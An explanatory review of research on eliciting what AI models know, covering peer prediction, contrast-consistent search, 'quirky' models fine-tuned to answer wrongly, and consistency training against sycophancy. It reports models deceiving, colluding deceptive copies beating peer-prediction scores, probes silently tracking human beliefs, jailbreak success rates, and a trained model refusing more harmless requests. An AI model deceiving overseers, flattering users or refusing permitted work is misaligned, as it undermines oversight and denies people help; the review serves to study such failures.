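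Suppose two inspectors separately test the diamond, which is equally likely to be real or fake. A real diamond passes a test 80% of the time, and a fake passes 30% of the time. If one inspector's test is a pass, the chance that the other's is also a pass is 66%. If it is a fail, the chance is 41%. The scheme uses each report to make one of these forecasts, then pays

payment = 1 + ln(probability that the forecast gave to the other inspector's report)

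If the other inspector is honest, an inspector whose test shows a fail expects to earn 0.32 by reporting the fail and 0.19 by claiming a pass. After a pass, the inspector expects to earn 0.36 by reporting honestly and 0.23 by lying. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, meaning neither inspector can gain by changing strategy alone.

This result requires each inspector to want to maximize the expected payment and to expect the other to be honest. An inspector who finds a pass must also have different expectations about the other's result than one who finds a fail. The inspectors must have the same prior probabilities, and *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) points out that the scheme requires knowing those probabilities.

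In another equilibrium, both inspectors always report a pass without looking at the diamond. Each earns 0.59, and an inspector who reported a fail instead would earn only 0.11. Inspectors earn more in this uninformative equilibrium than by reporting honestly, which earns 0.34 on average.

A different score can remove this advantage. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use a separate model, the expert, to predict one participant's answer with and without seeing another's:

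score = log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

If everyone always reports a pass, an expert who knows this gains nothing from seeing a report, so the score is zero. Honest inspectors would score about 0.03 on average. Qiu and colleagues prove that when all participants and experts share the same prior, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher score. Other equilibria may give the same score, however. If both inspectors swapped "pass" and "fail" and the expert knew it, their reports would be just as informative about each other.

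### Surprisingly common answers

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, from 2004, does not need to know the prior. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts how the others will answer. In the version that Mytsyk and colleagues use, a respondent who gives answer k receives

score = ln(x_k / y_k) + Σ_j x_j ln(p_j / x_j)

Here x_j is the share of respondents who gave answer j, p_j is the respondent's prediction of that share, and y_k is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for answer k. The first term rewards answers that are more common than people predicted, and the second rewards accurate predictions.

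This score can favour a minority. Suppose the 18 simulators predict that 1% of the group will report tampering, and the 2 translators correctly predict 10%.

| Reporters | Answer | Score for the answer | Score for the prediction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 human simulators | Safe | −0.09 | −0.14 | −0.23 |
| 2 direct translators | Tampered | 2.07 | 0 | 2.07 |

The two translators now win easily, but two simulators with an arbitrary exception that happened to apply to this case would too. The advantage also disappears if the simulators learn to predict that 10% of the group will report tampering, because both answers are then exactly as common as expected, so all the scores are zero.

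Honesty is an equilibrium of Prelec's scheme if the population is large, the respondents share a prior, and each has a private signal drawn independently from the same unknown distribution of answers. Different signals must also lead to different beliefs about the other respondents. Reporters fit these conditions badly because they all read the same latent state and differ in how they were trained to answer, not in the evidence they have seen. The scheme also doesn't reward correct answers as such. Mytsyk and colleagues note that in their setting the distribution describes the language model's own belief, which may be wrong.

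### Experiments with language models

Mytsyk and colleagues used the truth serum to reduce sycophancy, the tendency of language models to go along with a user's opinion. For each true-or-false question, they sampled a group of responses from one model, scored each response against the group, and trained the model to produce higher-scoring responses. They used no correct answers in training. On their benchmark, the trained model changed its answer under user pressure 4% of the time, down from 23% before training, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%.

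Mytsyk and colleagues also tried three related schemes. Two variants designed for small groups did not reduce sycophancy, although honesty is an equilibrium in both. The third, which also rewards rarer answers more, did reduce it. They conjecture that this extra reward produces the improvement, but caution that they tested only four schemes on one dataset. A sycophantic answer resembles a human simulator's because it follows what a person believes. But here the model could often give the right answer when it wasn't pressured, whereas a human simulator may never give the right answer about an undetectable theft.

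Qiu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, which reduced its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores, and it recovered most of the lost accuracy. The expert that produced the scores had only 135 million parameters, yet this method worked better than having a model with 7 billion parameters judge the answers directly. When they tested how well each method identified deceptive answers, direct judging did worse than guessing against models 5 to 20 times the judge's size, while peer prediction still worked against models more than 100 times the expert's size.

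The scores' correlation with accuracy was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, close to zero in the humanities, and −0.56 in general knowledge. The method did better with small experts than large ones, perhaps because an expert that can work out the answer itself has less need of other answers.

Some schemes reward agreement more directly. In *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025), several models judge another model's response and earn rewards for agreeing with each other. Training then aligns the responding model with the majority verdict of the confident judges. Mytsyk and colleagues cite Denisov-Blanch and colleagues (2026), who warn that combining models' answers by polling gives no consistent gain in accuracy and can amplify shared misconceptions.

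Peer prediction can fail in a similar way. Qiu and colleagues had four copies of the same model answer questions, with some instructed to deceive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, honest answers scored higher when one copy was deceptive, but deceptive answers scored higher when two or three were. A much smaller expert still favoured honesty with two deceivers and gave mixed results with three. The theorems cover only participants who deceive independently, and the paper leaves collusion as an open problem. Human simulators' wrong answers would match even without collusion, because the simulators imitate the same people.

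## Probes chosen for logical consistency in language models

Researchers have tested consistency penalties on language models mostly with a very small reporter and one rule of logic. The reporter is a **probe**, a classifier that turns a network's activations into a score. Most probes are linear: they multiply each activation by a weight, add up the results and convert the total into a number between 0 and 1. The language model serves as the predictor, and researchers look for weights that give true statements high scores and false ones low scores.

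A statement and its negation cannot both be true. A human simulator satisfies this rule as well as a direct translator does, so in theory the rule cannot distinguish them. The rule might still work in practice if truth were the easiest consistent feature to find in a model's activations.

### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe without labelled answers. CCS keeps the penalty from a reporter's training loss and drops the answer loss. It turns each yes-or-no question into a **contrast pair**, two texts that differ only in the answer, such as "Is 22+59=237? Yes" and "Is 22+59=237? No". It then records the language model's activations at the end of each text.

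These activations differ both because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No" and because one text is true and the other false. To remove the effect of the word, Burns and colleagues subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". Suppose one activation is 5 after "Yes" and −5 after "No", plus 1 if the text is true and minus 1 if it is false. If "yes" is the right answer to half of the questions, the "Yes" texts have values of 6 and 4, with an average of 5. Subtracting the average leaves +1 for true texts and −1 for false ones, for both "Yes" and "No" texts.

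The probe then gives a score p+ to the "Yes" text and p− to the "No" text. Training adjusts its weights to reduce the average over all pairs of

loss = (p+ − (1 − p−))² + min(p+, p−)²

The first term is zero when the two scores add up to 1. A probe that scores everything 0.5 would make this term zero, so the second term pushes the lower score towards 0. To answer a question, the method averages p+ and 1 − p−, and treats an average above 0.5 as "yes".

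Swapping p+ and p− throughout reverses every answer but leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss cannot determine which answers mean "true". Burns and colleagues used whichever of the two interpretations was more accurate on the test questions. They suggest that conjunctions could resolve the ambiguity without labels, since "A and B" can be true only when both A and B are true.

They tested the method with six language models on ten sets of questions, covering tasks such as judging whether a review is positive and answering questions about a passage. The averages below leave out one model, T0, because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten sets.

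| Method | Uses labels? | Average accuracy | Variation between prompts (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model directly | No | 62.8% | 6.9 |
| Asking directly, with answers balanced 50/50 | No | 67.2% | 6.1 |
| Largest direction of variation | No | 70.1% | 4.1 |
| Contrast-consistent search | No | 71.2% | 3.2 |
| Logistic regression, a supervised probe | Yes | 83.7% | 2.4 |

The probe beat the model's own answers by 4 percentage points after balancing, and its accuracy varied about half as much with the wording of the prompt. In UnifiedQA, a prefix of wrongly answered questions reduced the accuracy of direct answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. Burns and colleagues took this as early evidence that a probe could recover a model's knowledge even when its output is false. But a prefix of correct answers had a similar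 effect, so they thought the prefix of wrong answers might have reduced accuracy simply because it was unusual.

The third row uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction in which the differences between the two activations in each pair vary most. PCA ignores consistency but scored only 1.1 points lower, an early sign that the consistency rule may contribute little.

Burns and colleagues noted that the method needs a model that actively evaluates whether its input is true, and that nobody knows exactly when models do this. They had not tested the method on models that lie.

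### A human's belief has the same loss

Suppose designers used the method on the SmartVault after a theft that leaves no trace, and asked, "Is the diamond on the pedestal?" One probe finds a feature in the activations that represents whether the diamond is really there. Another finds a feature that represents whether a human would agree that it is.

| What the probe detects | p+ | p− | First term | Second term | Loss | Answer |
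|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is there | 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.0001 | 0.0009 | 0.001 | No |
| A human would agree | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.0001 | 0.0009 | 0.001 | Yes |
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | None |

The probe that detects human agreement is a human simulator. A human who believes the diamond is on the pedestal also believes that it isn't missing, so the probe's scores for the two statements add up to about 1, and its loss is as low as that of a probe that detects the truth.

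Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that for any way of sorting questions into two groups, however arbitrary, some probe has a loss of exactly zero. Let h be 1 for questions in one group and 0 for the others. The probe with p+ = h and p− = 1 − h has zero loss because its two scores always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0. With 1,000 questions, there are 2^1,000 such probes.

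Their second theorem covers probes with less extreme scores. For any probe and any set of questions, replacing each score p with 1 − p on those questions leaves the loss unchanged. If the "yes" and "no" versions of a question score 0.98 and 0.03, the new scores are 0.02 and 0.97, and the answer changes from "yes" to "no". The proof uses a corrected loss, because the original one favours confident scores near 0 but not near 1. For instance, a probe that must give every text the same score has its lowest original loss at 0.4, though nothing about the problem makes a score below 0.5 more appropriate.

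The theorems show only that these probes exist. A linear probe may be unable to represent most arbitrary sortings, and training may never find these probes. The probe that training finds depends on what is easiest to find in the activations, which Farquhar and colleagues investigated experimentally.

### Distracting words and a character's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues used three language models, including the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, and trained each type of probe from 50 random starting points. In one experiment, they asked whether film reviews were positive or negative and added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. With Chinchilla, the accuracy of the unsupervised methods on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing. PCA and a clustering method sorted the prompts by the added word. The results for contrast-consistent search varied with the probe's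 starting weights, and a substantial number of the 50 probes identified the added word perfectly.

Real datasets are unlikely to contain such a distraction, so they also tried one closer to the human simulator. The prompt described Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies, then gave a randomly chosen opinion of the review as hers. The unsupervised probes mostly predicted Alice's opinion rather than whether the review was positive. T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, was less affected at first, but showed a similar pattern when the prompt repeated Alice's opinion several times.

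The probes may not have found a representation of what Alice believes. In each contrast pair, exactly one text ends with the word Alice used, so a probe that detects a repeated word also has a very low loss. Farquhar and colleagues accept this alternative explanation. The prompt also stated that everyone copies Alice, which makes her opinion a good guide to how the text will continue.

In a third test, which avoided the repeated word, Alice sorted texts by topic and always gave the wrong answer for companies because she dislikes capitalism. The probes had to judge new texts she had not yet given an opinion on. With Chinchilla, almost half of the probes trained with contrast-consistent search gave Alice's wrong answer for companies but did well on other topics. These probes differed from the ones that answered correctly only in their starting weights. PCA and clustering mostly gave the right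 answers.

Innocuous changes in prompt wording also affected the probes' accuracy. On a set of questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions, the probes were more accurate when the prompt told the model to interpret each question literally. Researchers have no principled way to choose between such prompts when they can't check the answers. Contrast-consistent search and PCA also agreed with each other more often than two independent methods with the same accuracy would, which is further evidence that the consistency loss contributed little to the results.

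A probe trained with labels worked well throughout, so the activations still contained the right answers. The unsupervised methods instead found whatever was most prominent. For a reporter, the outcome therefore depends on whether the predictor represents the truth more prominently than what people believe, and the penalty does not control that.

### Are there only a few truth-like features?

In the essay *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme* (2022), Burns argued that unsupervised methods are more likely than supervised ones to keep working as models surpass people. Burns accepted that several features may look like truth, but expected them to be few enough for researchers to list them all and identify the one that represents the model's own knowledge.

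If this is right, the loss would only have to reduce the possibilities to a short list, rather than single out the truth. Choosing among eight candidates takes only 3 bits of information. Designers could ask people for their best guesses on questions they are unsure about, then discard the candidate whose answers match those guesses.

Farquhar and colleagues doubt that only a few features would pass a consistency test. Language models can represent many features, and representing superstitions and the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people helps them predict internet text. Each set of beliefs is roughly consistent, so each would pass. Farquhar and colleagues cite Huben (2022), who suggested that a model's ability to play many roles could give it many truth-like features, and Roger (2023), who built several different probes that all had low loss and high accuracy.

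The available evidence doesn't show how many such features a large model has. Farquhar and colleagues added distractions to their prompts, so their experiments show that a consistent false feature can be more prominent than the truth, but not that there are hundreds of them. Even so, removing the labellers' own beliefs from the list would leave other people's beliefs, which the designers would also need to recognize.

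### "Quirky" models that err for Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested probes on models that give false answers despite having learned the right ones. They made 12 sets of true-or-false questions and fine-tuned eight language models on each, for 96 models in total. The models learned to answer correctly when a prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contained the name Bob. For example, Bob accepts the answer to an addition problem only if its first digit is one too high, so he agrees that 47 + 38 = 95 and rejects 85.

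In the main test, the researchers trained the probes on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest. On Alice's questions, the correct answer is the same as what the model is about to output, so it is unclear which of the two a probe has found. On Bob's questions the two differ, just as a direct translator and a human simulator give different answers about an undetectable theft.

The results use AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A probe that learned Bob's mistakes scored 0.53 on average, and one trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts scored 0.87. Mallen and colleagues measured how much of this gap each method recovered:

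share recovered = (AUROC − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53)

| Probe | Training examples | Share recovered | Equivalent AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, on contrast pairs | Alice's easy questions | 75% | 0.79 |
| Contrast-consistent search | Alice's easy questions | 54% | 0.71 |
| PCA on contrast pairs | Alice's easy questions | 54% | 0.71 |
| PCA on contrast pairs | All questions | 36% | 0.65 |
| Contrast-consistent search | All questions | 15% | 0.58 |

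The last two rows are the most damaging for unsupervised probes. The main advantage of these probes is that they can be trained on questions nobody can label, but training on such questions made them much worse, even though the researchers used correct answers to decide which end of each probe's scale meant "true". PCA again did at least as well as the consistency loss.

Supervised probes on the later layers sometimes learned to copy the model's output, so the choice of layer mattered. The unsupervised, consistency-based probes rarely did this, and their accuracy on Alice's questions was a good guide to their accuracy on Bob's. Mallen and colleagues suggest looking for a supervised method with the same tendency. However, the unsupervised probes were sensitive to wording. On Mistral 7B, contrast-consistent search recovered 67% of the gap with one fixed prompt format but none of it (−1%) with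 a mixture of formats. The supervised probe on contrast pairs fell from 87% to 83% with the same change.

These models are an easier case than the SmartVault. They could already answer correctly before fine-tuning, which makes them do so whenever the name Alice appears. Bob's errors also follow simple rules, whereas a human simulator has a full model of how people reason. The results show that a simple translator exists for this kind of knowledge, and that using a few trusted labels was a more reliable way to find it than using consistency.

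*MechELK* (2026) reuses these models among its benchmarks. One of its measures is the similarity between the directions found for paraphrases of a question. A direction that represents what people believe could also score well, since rewording a question seldom changes what they believe.

### The 2026 benchmark

Working with researchers at Anthropic, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of these methods in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), which they also summarized on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog. They argue that earlier tests were too easy because truth was usually the most prominent feature, the training examples were half true and half false, and every question had an answer the model could work out. They built datasets that remove each of these advantages.

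| What they changed | Data | What could mislead a method |
|---|---|---|
| Added a prominent feature | School maths problems, each with one right and one wrong solution | A professor's stated answer, extra punctuation, or a different verb tense |
| Used data with two strong features | Statements by politicians, to sort by factual accuracy | Whether the statement leans left |
| Used data with two strong features | Comments on news sites, to sort by sexual content | Whether the comment is toxic |
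| Unbalanced the examples | Maths solutions, from 0% to 100% correct | Few or no examples of one kind |
| Unbalanced the examples | Sequences of ten computer commands, 50%, 99% or 100% safe | Few or no malicious examples |
| Included impossible questions | Maths solutions mixed with political opinions | Claims with no right answer |

The methods included contrast-consistent search, PCA, and a probe trained on labels from a much easier task, judging whether one number is larger than another. Another method was bootstrapped prompting, in which the model labels examples, then labels them again with its own earlier labels in the prompt. Random probes and methods with access to correct labels served as comparisons. All the experiments used Llama 3.1, an openly available model from 2024, in versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

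They also tested two possible improvements. One adds the consistency loss to the loss on easy labelled questions, which is almost exactly the formula for training a reporter. The other combines the scores of up to 256 probes in an ensemble. The ensemble also partly tests Burns's argument, because it relies on at least one of the prominent features being the right one.

The researchers gave the unsupervised probes help that real designers would not have. They used the layer where contrast-consistent search had done best on the unmodified maths problems, and they treated whichever end of the scale gave the higher AUROC as "true".

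### What the probes found

The professor's opinion reduced accuracy the most. The prompt stated that a professor thought the answer was a certain number, chosen at random from the two solutions, and the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation changed the accuracy of most methods by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The researchers think this is because the opinion is the most prominent of the three features. It is also the closest to what a human simulator reports.

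*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposed a remedy for such distractions. It groups the contrast pairs by their activations and normalizes each group separately, which subtracts the group's average and so removes features that the whole group shares. When Canavan and colleagues tried it on the problems with a professor's opinion, it did not noticeably improve either contrast-consistent search or PCA.

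The datasets with two strong features show the same problem without any added text. When the prompt asked whether a politician's statement was accurate, every method except the PCA ensembles gave answers that matched its political leaning better than its accuracy. With the news comments, every method except bootstrapped prompting gave answers that matched toxicity about as well as, or better than, sexual content, even when the prompt asked about sexual content. Neither of these two methods avoided the problem on both datasets.

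One method for building the ensembles gave each new probe a weight of +1 if it agreed with the existing ensemble on more than half of the examples, and −1 otherwise. This favours whatever most of the probes detect. Another method weighted each probe by its AUROC on the easy number comparisons, which gives a probe with 0.9 about 20 times the weight of one with 0.6. But performance on an easy task cannot be used to identify probes that will follow an irrelevant feature found only in the hard task.

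An imbalance between true and false claims interferes with normalization. In the earlier illustration, if every claim in the training set is true, every "Yes" text has the value 6 and every "No" text has −6. Subtracting the averages leaves zero everywhere, which removes the difference between true and false along with the difference between "Yes" and "No". If 99% of the claims are true, the variance that truth produces after normalization is about 0.04, compared with 1 for a balanced set, so almost any other feature can be more prominent.

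The maths results only partly matched this reasoning. Contrast-consistent search and PCA did significantly worse when all the training solutions were correct, but as well as usual or better when all were incorrect. The researchers call this surprising because both cases should remove the same information.

The command sequences are closer to real use, because an overseer will usually have many examples of safe behaviour and few or none of attacks. Even with balanced examples, the unsupervised methods did poorly, partly because of prominent features such as answer length. With 99% or 100% safe examples, the only method to exceed an AUROC of 0.75 was the probe trained on number comparisons, which reached 0.87 with the larger model. This probe is not trained on the command sequences, so their balance cannot affect it. With the smaller model, it reached only 0.67, while contrast-consistent search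 reached 0.75 when its examples were balanced.

For the impossible questions, a good method should give extreme scores to right and wrong maths solutions and middling scores to political opinions. Canavan and colleagues measured this with

relative confidence = ½ × variance of the maths scores / variance of the combined scores

where the combined set contains equal numbers of both kinds. If right solutions score +1, wrong ones score −1 and every opinion scores 0, relative confidence is 100%. If the opinions also score +1 or −1, it is 50%. If a probe has only learned to separate politics from maths, and gives every opinion a score of 3, it is 18%.

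Every unsupervised method and every method trained on easy questions scored below 60%, including some with an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths. Some learned to distinguish maths from politics, and bootstrapped prompting classified all politically liberal answers as correct. The rule that a statement or its negation must be true encourages this, because the second term of the loss penalizes uncertain answers. Training a reporter this way would give it little incentive to report that the predictor does not know where the diamond is.

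### How far the benchmark reaches

Canavan and colleagues conclude that no technique works reliably on all three challenges, that the two new ideas help only in part, and that earlier tests probably overstated how well the methods work. They worry most about silent failure. These methods are meant for cases where nobody can check the answers, such as detecting an AI that breaks the law in ways humans would not notice, so a probe that had found the wrong feature might give no sign of it until something went badly wrong. They recommend testing new methods on data that has the same difficulties as the intended use.

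Their evidence from mixing maths with politics is weaker than the rest. They acknowledge that the mix is unrealistic and made it easy for a probe to sort by subject. They also think designers might rebalance the examples by first guessing the labels with a weak classifier, though the other two problems could affect that classifier too. They did not study AI systems that deliberately interfere with the probes, or consistency rules more sophisticated than those of contrast-consistent search and bootstrapping. Stronger models might represent either truth or human beliefs more prominently, and testing two sizes of one model cannot show which.

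Canavan and colleagues' comparison included the most successful unsupervised method of recent years only indirectly. That method, from Wen, Ankner and colleagues' *Unsupervised Elicitation*, searches for labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another, then fine-tunes the model on them. The paper reports results competitive with training on human labels for common misconceptions, maths and judging helpfulness. Canavan and colleagues left out methods that fine-tune the model. They used bootstrapped prompting as a substitute because it takes less compute and earlier work had found its labels about as accurate. Their results are therefore relevant to how such a method chooses its labels, but not to the effects of training a model's stated answers to be consistent.

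## Training language models to answer consistently

Designers can train a language model itself to answer consistently, rather than reading its activations with a probe. The model is then both predictor and reporter, and the penalty applies to conflicts among its own answers.

### Ignoring a user's hint

Language models often change their answers because of details that shouldn't matter. If a user writes "I think the answer is B", the model becomes more likely to choose B, and it may then write step-by-step reasoning in favour of B without mentioning the hint. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, trained a model to ignore such hints:

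1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question without a hint, and save its response.
2. Add a hint in favour of an answer chosen at random.
3. Train the model to give the saved response to the question with the hint.

The saved response stays fixed, and the loss is the usual one for predicting text:

loss = −log P(saved response | question with hint)

Nobody checks whether the saved response is correct, so the method needs no labels.

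Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, on 10,000 of these pairs mixed with ordinary instructions. They trained a control model on its own saved responses to the questions without hints. They measured the effect of a hint as how often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the prompt favoured it, minus how often it chose that answer without the hint.

| What the prompt contains | Before training | Control | After training |
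|---|---|---|---|
| The user suggests an answer (used in training) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| An earlier example with a wrong label | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| A black square that marked the right answers in earlier examples | 52% | 34% | 21% |
| An irrelevant fact about one option | 14% | 12% | 6% |
| A flawed argument for a wrong answer | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| Two options in swapped order (how often the choice changes) | 51% | 48% | 49% |
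| Average of all eight biases not used in training | 43% | 38% | 27% |

Training on one kind of hint also reduced the effect of most others. Option order was an exception, perhaps because reordering adds no text that the model could learn to ignore. The training didn't make the model more consistent across rewordings of a question. Over ten paraphrases, the entropy of its answers was 1.01 bits before training and 1.10 bits afterwards.

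### Matching activations instead of answers

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared this method with one that works on activations. They first ran a small model, Gemma 2 2B, on a question with a hint, but replaced its activations with those from the same question without the hint. The model then avoided the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%. To build this effect into the model's weights, they trained it to reduce

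loss = average of ‖h(question with hint) − h₀(question without hint)‖²

Here h is the model's activations and h₀ is its fixed activations from before training. The average covers every layer, but only the text that the two prompts share at the end, because training on all positions made the model's behaviour diverge.

For comparison, they trained some models to prefer the response given without the hint over the one given with it (preference training), and others to copy responses from an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The table shows how often each model avoided a user's wrong suggestion.

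| Model | Before training | Matching answers | Matching activations | Preference training | Older model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 49% | 62% | 64% | 72% | 62% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70% | 80% | 82% | 72% | 70% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62% | 74% | 73% | 66% | 64% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68% | 80% | 80% | 73% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% | 89% | 87% | 73% | 81% |

Training the models to match answers changed their accuracy on exam questions without hints by less than 2 percentage points. Training Gemini to copy the older model's answers reduced its accuracy from 90% to 66%. A model trained to match target answers also learns their mistakes, whoever wrote them.

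The two consistency methods also changed the model in different ways. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B to match its answers on the two prompts, its activations on them moved further apart, so identical answers don't have to come from similar computations.

They also tried both methods on jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request so that the model will answer it. On one set of attacks, matching answers reduced the success rate against Gemini from 68% to 3%, while matching activations reduced it only to 52%. But matching answers also made the model refuse more harmless requests that looked harmful. On one test, the share it answered fell from 98% to 73%. The researchers kept only requests that the model had refused when asked plainly. They warn that without this filter, the training could make a model consistently unsafe.

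### The answer the model gives anyway

These methods remove the errors that a hint causes but keep the errors the model makes without one. Suppose the designers apply one of these methods to the SmartVault after a theft that leaves no trace, and ask whether the diamond is still on the pedestal.

| Reporter | Answer without a hint | Answer when the user suspects a theft | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
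| Direct translator | No | No | None |
| Human simulator | Yes | Yes | None |
| Reporter that agrees with the user | Yes | No | High |

The human simulator gets no penalty as long as the person it simulates has watched the footage and ignores the hint. The reporter that agrees with the user gets a high penalty, even though its second answer is correct. Training would replace that answer with "yes", its answer without the hint.

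Similarly, if a model repeats the misconception that people use only 10% of their brains no matter what the user suggests, its answers already match, so the loss doesn't correct them. Before training, GPT-3.5 answered 62.9% of the test questions correctly without hints. If the training questions were about as hard, more than a third of the saved responses were wrong. GPT-3.5's accuracy after training was 61.5%.

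Chua and colleagues make a narrower claim for the method. They call an explanation faithful if a reader can use it to predict how the model will behave on other inputs. A model fails this test if a hint reverses its reasoning, even if both lines of reasoning look sound. They found that on one set of hinted questions, 27% of GPT-3.5's responses argued coherently for the wrong answer that the prompt favoured, and training reduced this to 15%. A human labeller could easily approve such an argument, so consistency training can remove some errors that human feedback would reward.

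### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, applied consistency to a whole set of answers. Their method, internal coherence maximization, labels a set of claims as true or false without human help, then fine-tunes the model on those labels. It looks for the labels with the highest

score = α × Σ log P(label | claim, all the other labelled claims) − number of contradictions

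The first part is **mutual predictability**, which is high when a pretrained language model can predict each label from all the others. The second part is the number of pairs of labels that can't both be right, such as "true" for two different answers to one maths problem. The number α sets how much weight each part gets.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse of each. The contradiction rule requires exactly one true claim in each pair, which leaves four possible labellings. A model that has learned what "harmless" means can predict the sensible labels much more easily, so mutual predictability can distinguish a labelling from its exact opposite, which contrast-consistent search could not do.

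The search for the best labels uses a version of simulated annealing, a method that accepts some bad steps early on to avoid getting stuck:

1. Give random labels to a few claims, typically eight.
2. Pick a claim and give it the label that the model considers most likely, given all the others.
3. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent ways of labelling the two claims and keep the one with the best score.
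4. Accept the change if the total score rises. If it falls by an amount d, accept the change with probability e^(−d/T).
5. Lower the temperature T and repeat.

The temperature starts at 10 and falls slowly. The search accepts a change that lowers the score by 5 with a 61% chance at the start and about a 2% chance after 1,000 steps. It needed only two to four steps per claim on average.

Contradictions have little weight in the score. With α at its starting value of 50, raising the probability of one label from 90% to 94% adds about 2.2 points, while a contradictory pair subtracts 2 if the sum counts it in both orders. This helps explain why Wen and colleagues found many contradictions when they relied on the score alone, and added the third step to remove them.

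### Results without human labels

The table compares the accuracy of Llama 3.1 models after fine-tuning on different labels. It also includes contrast-consistent search, at its best layer.

| Task | Labels from the search | Benchmark's correct labels | Labels from GPT-4o | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking maths solutions | 77.0% | 78.1% | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| Questions about common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% | 81.9% | 63.0% |
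| Which of two responses is more helpful and harmless | 68.0% | 65.5% (one person's labels) | 65.2% | 53.0% |
| Which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% | 77.0% | – |

On the last task, five human annotators were right only 60% of the time. The method therefore isn't limited to what its human overseers can do, which is the main requirement for an honest reporter.

Wen and colleagues also used a variant of the method to train a reward model, which scores responses, from a pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet. They trained one assistant with this reward model and another with a reward model based on high-quality human labels. A separate reward model from Anthropic, which develops Claude, gave the two assistants similar average scores. The assistant trained without human labels did better on chat and safety but worse on maths and coding. With 5,000 examples, the human-labelled reward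 model was more accurate on average.

The contradiction rule mattered much less than mutual predictability. Removing the rule made accuracy on common misconceptions only moderately worse. But on helpfulness, the search without it nearly always gave every claim the same label, which is easy to predict but useless.

### Which concept the labels describe

Labels can be easy to predict because they are true, or because they follow some other idea the model knows well. Wen and colleagues supposed that someone liked only poems that mention the sun, and asked a model which of two poems was better. The method did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model's understanding of good poetry would lead it to prefer poems that mention the sun. They concluded that the method can elicit only concepts that are already **salient**, or prominent, to the pretrained model.

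The method correctly answered about 91% of the questions in a benchmark of common misconceptions. Many people get these questions wrong, but others know the right answers and have written about them, so a pretrained model can learn to distinguish what is true from what is widely believed. No such writing exists for a misconception that nearly everyone shares, or for the undetectable theft, so the result may not extend to those cases.

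In those cases, both "what is true" and "what a human would believe" could give contradiction-free labels, and the score would favour whichever was easier to predict. Suppose there are 100 claims and α is 50. If the model predicts each true label with 90% probability, the score is about −527. If it predicts each human belief with 95% probability, the score is about −256, and the search selects the human simulator's answers. If the probabilities were swapped, it would select the truth. The penalty therefore depends on the same unknown as the unsupervised probes do.

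Wen and colleagues also compared their labels with equally accurate ones whose errors were random, and the model learned better from their labels. They suspect this is because their labels match the model's own understanding of the task. If so, the remaining errors are probably systematic and consistent with the other labels, which makes them hard to find by checking for consistency.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical account of why such methods work. It defines coherence as the joint probability a model gives to its behaviour across many situations, and treats it as a regularizer. The more probable a set of answers is under the pretrained model, the fewer bits are needed to describe it using that model, so maximizing coherence favours answers that are simple relative to the model.

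The paper argues that a pretrained model is the best available standard because it is the closest practical approximation to the process that generated the data. But for a language model, that process is mostly people writing down what they believe, so common human beliefs may have short descriptions. This recalls the original worry that a human simulator is simpler than a direct translator.

### Finding errors when nobody knows the answer

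Consistency can also be used to test a model without training it. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, looked for rules that the true answers to related questions must satisfy. When a model's answers break such a rule, at least one of them is wrong, although the test doesn't identify which.

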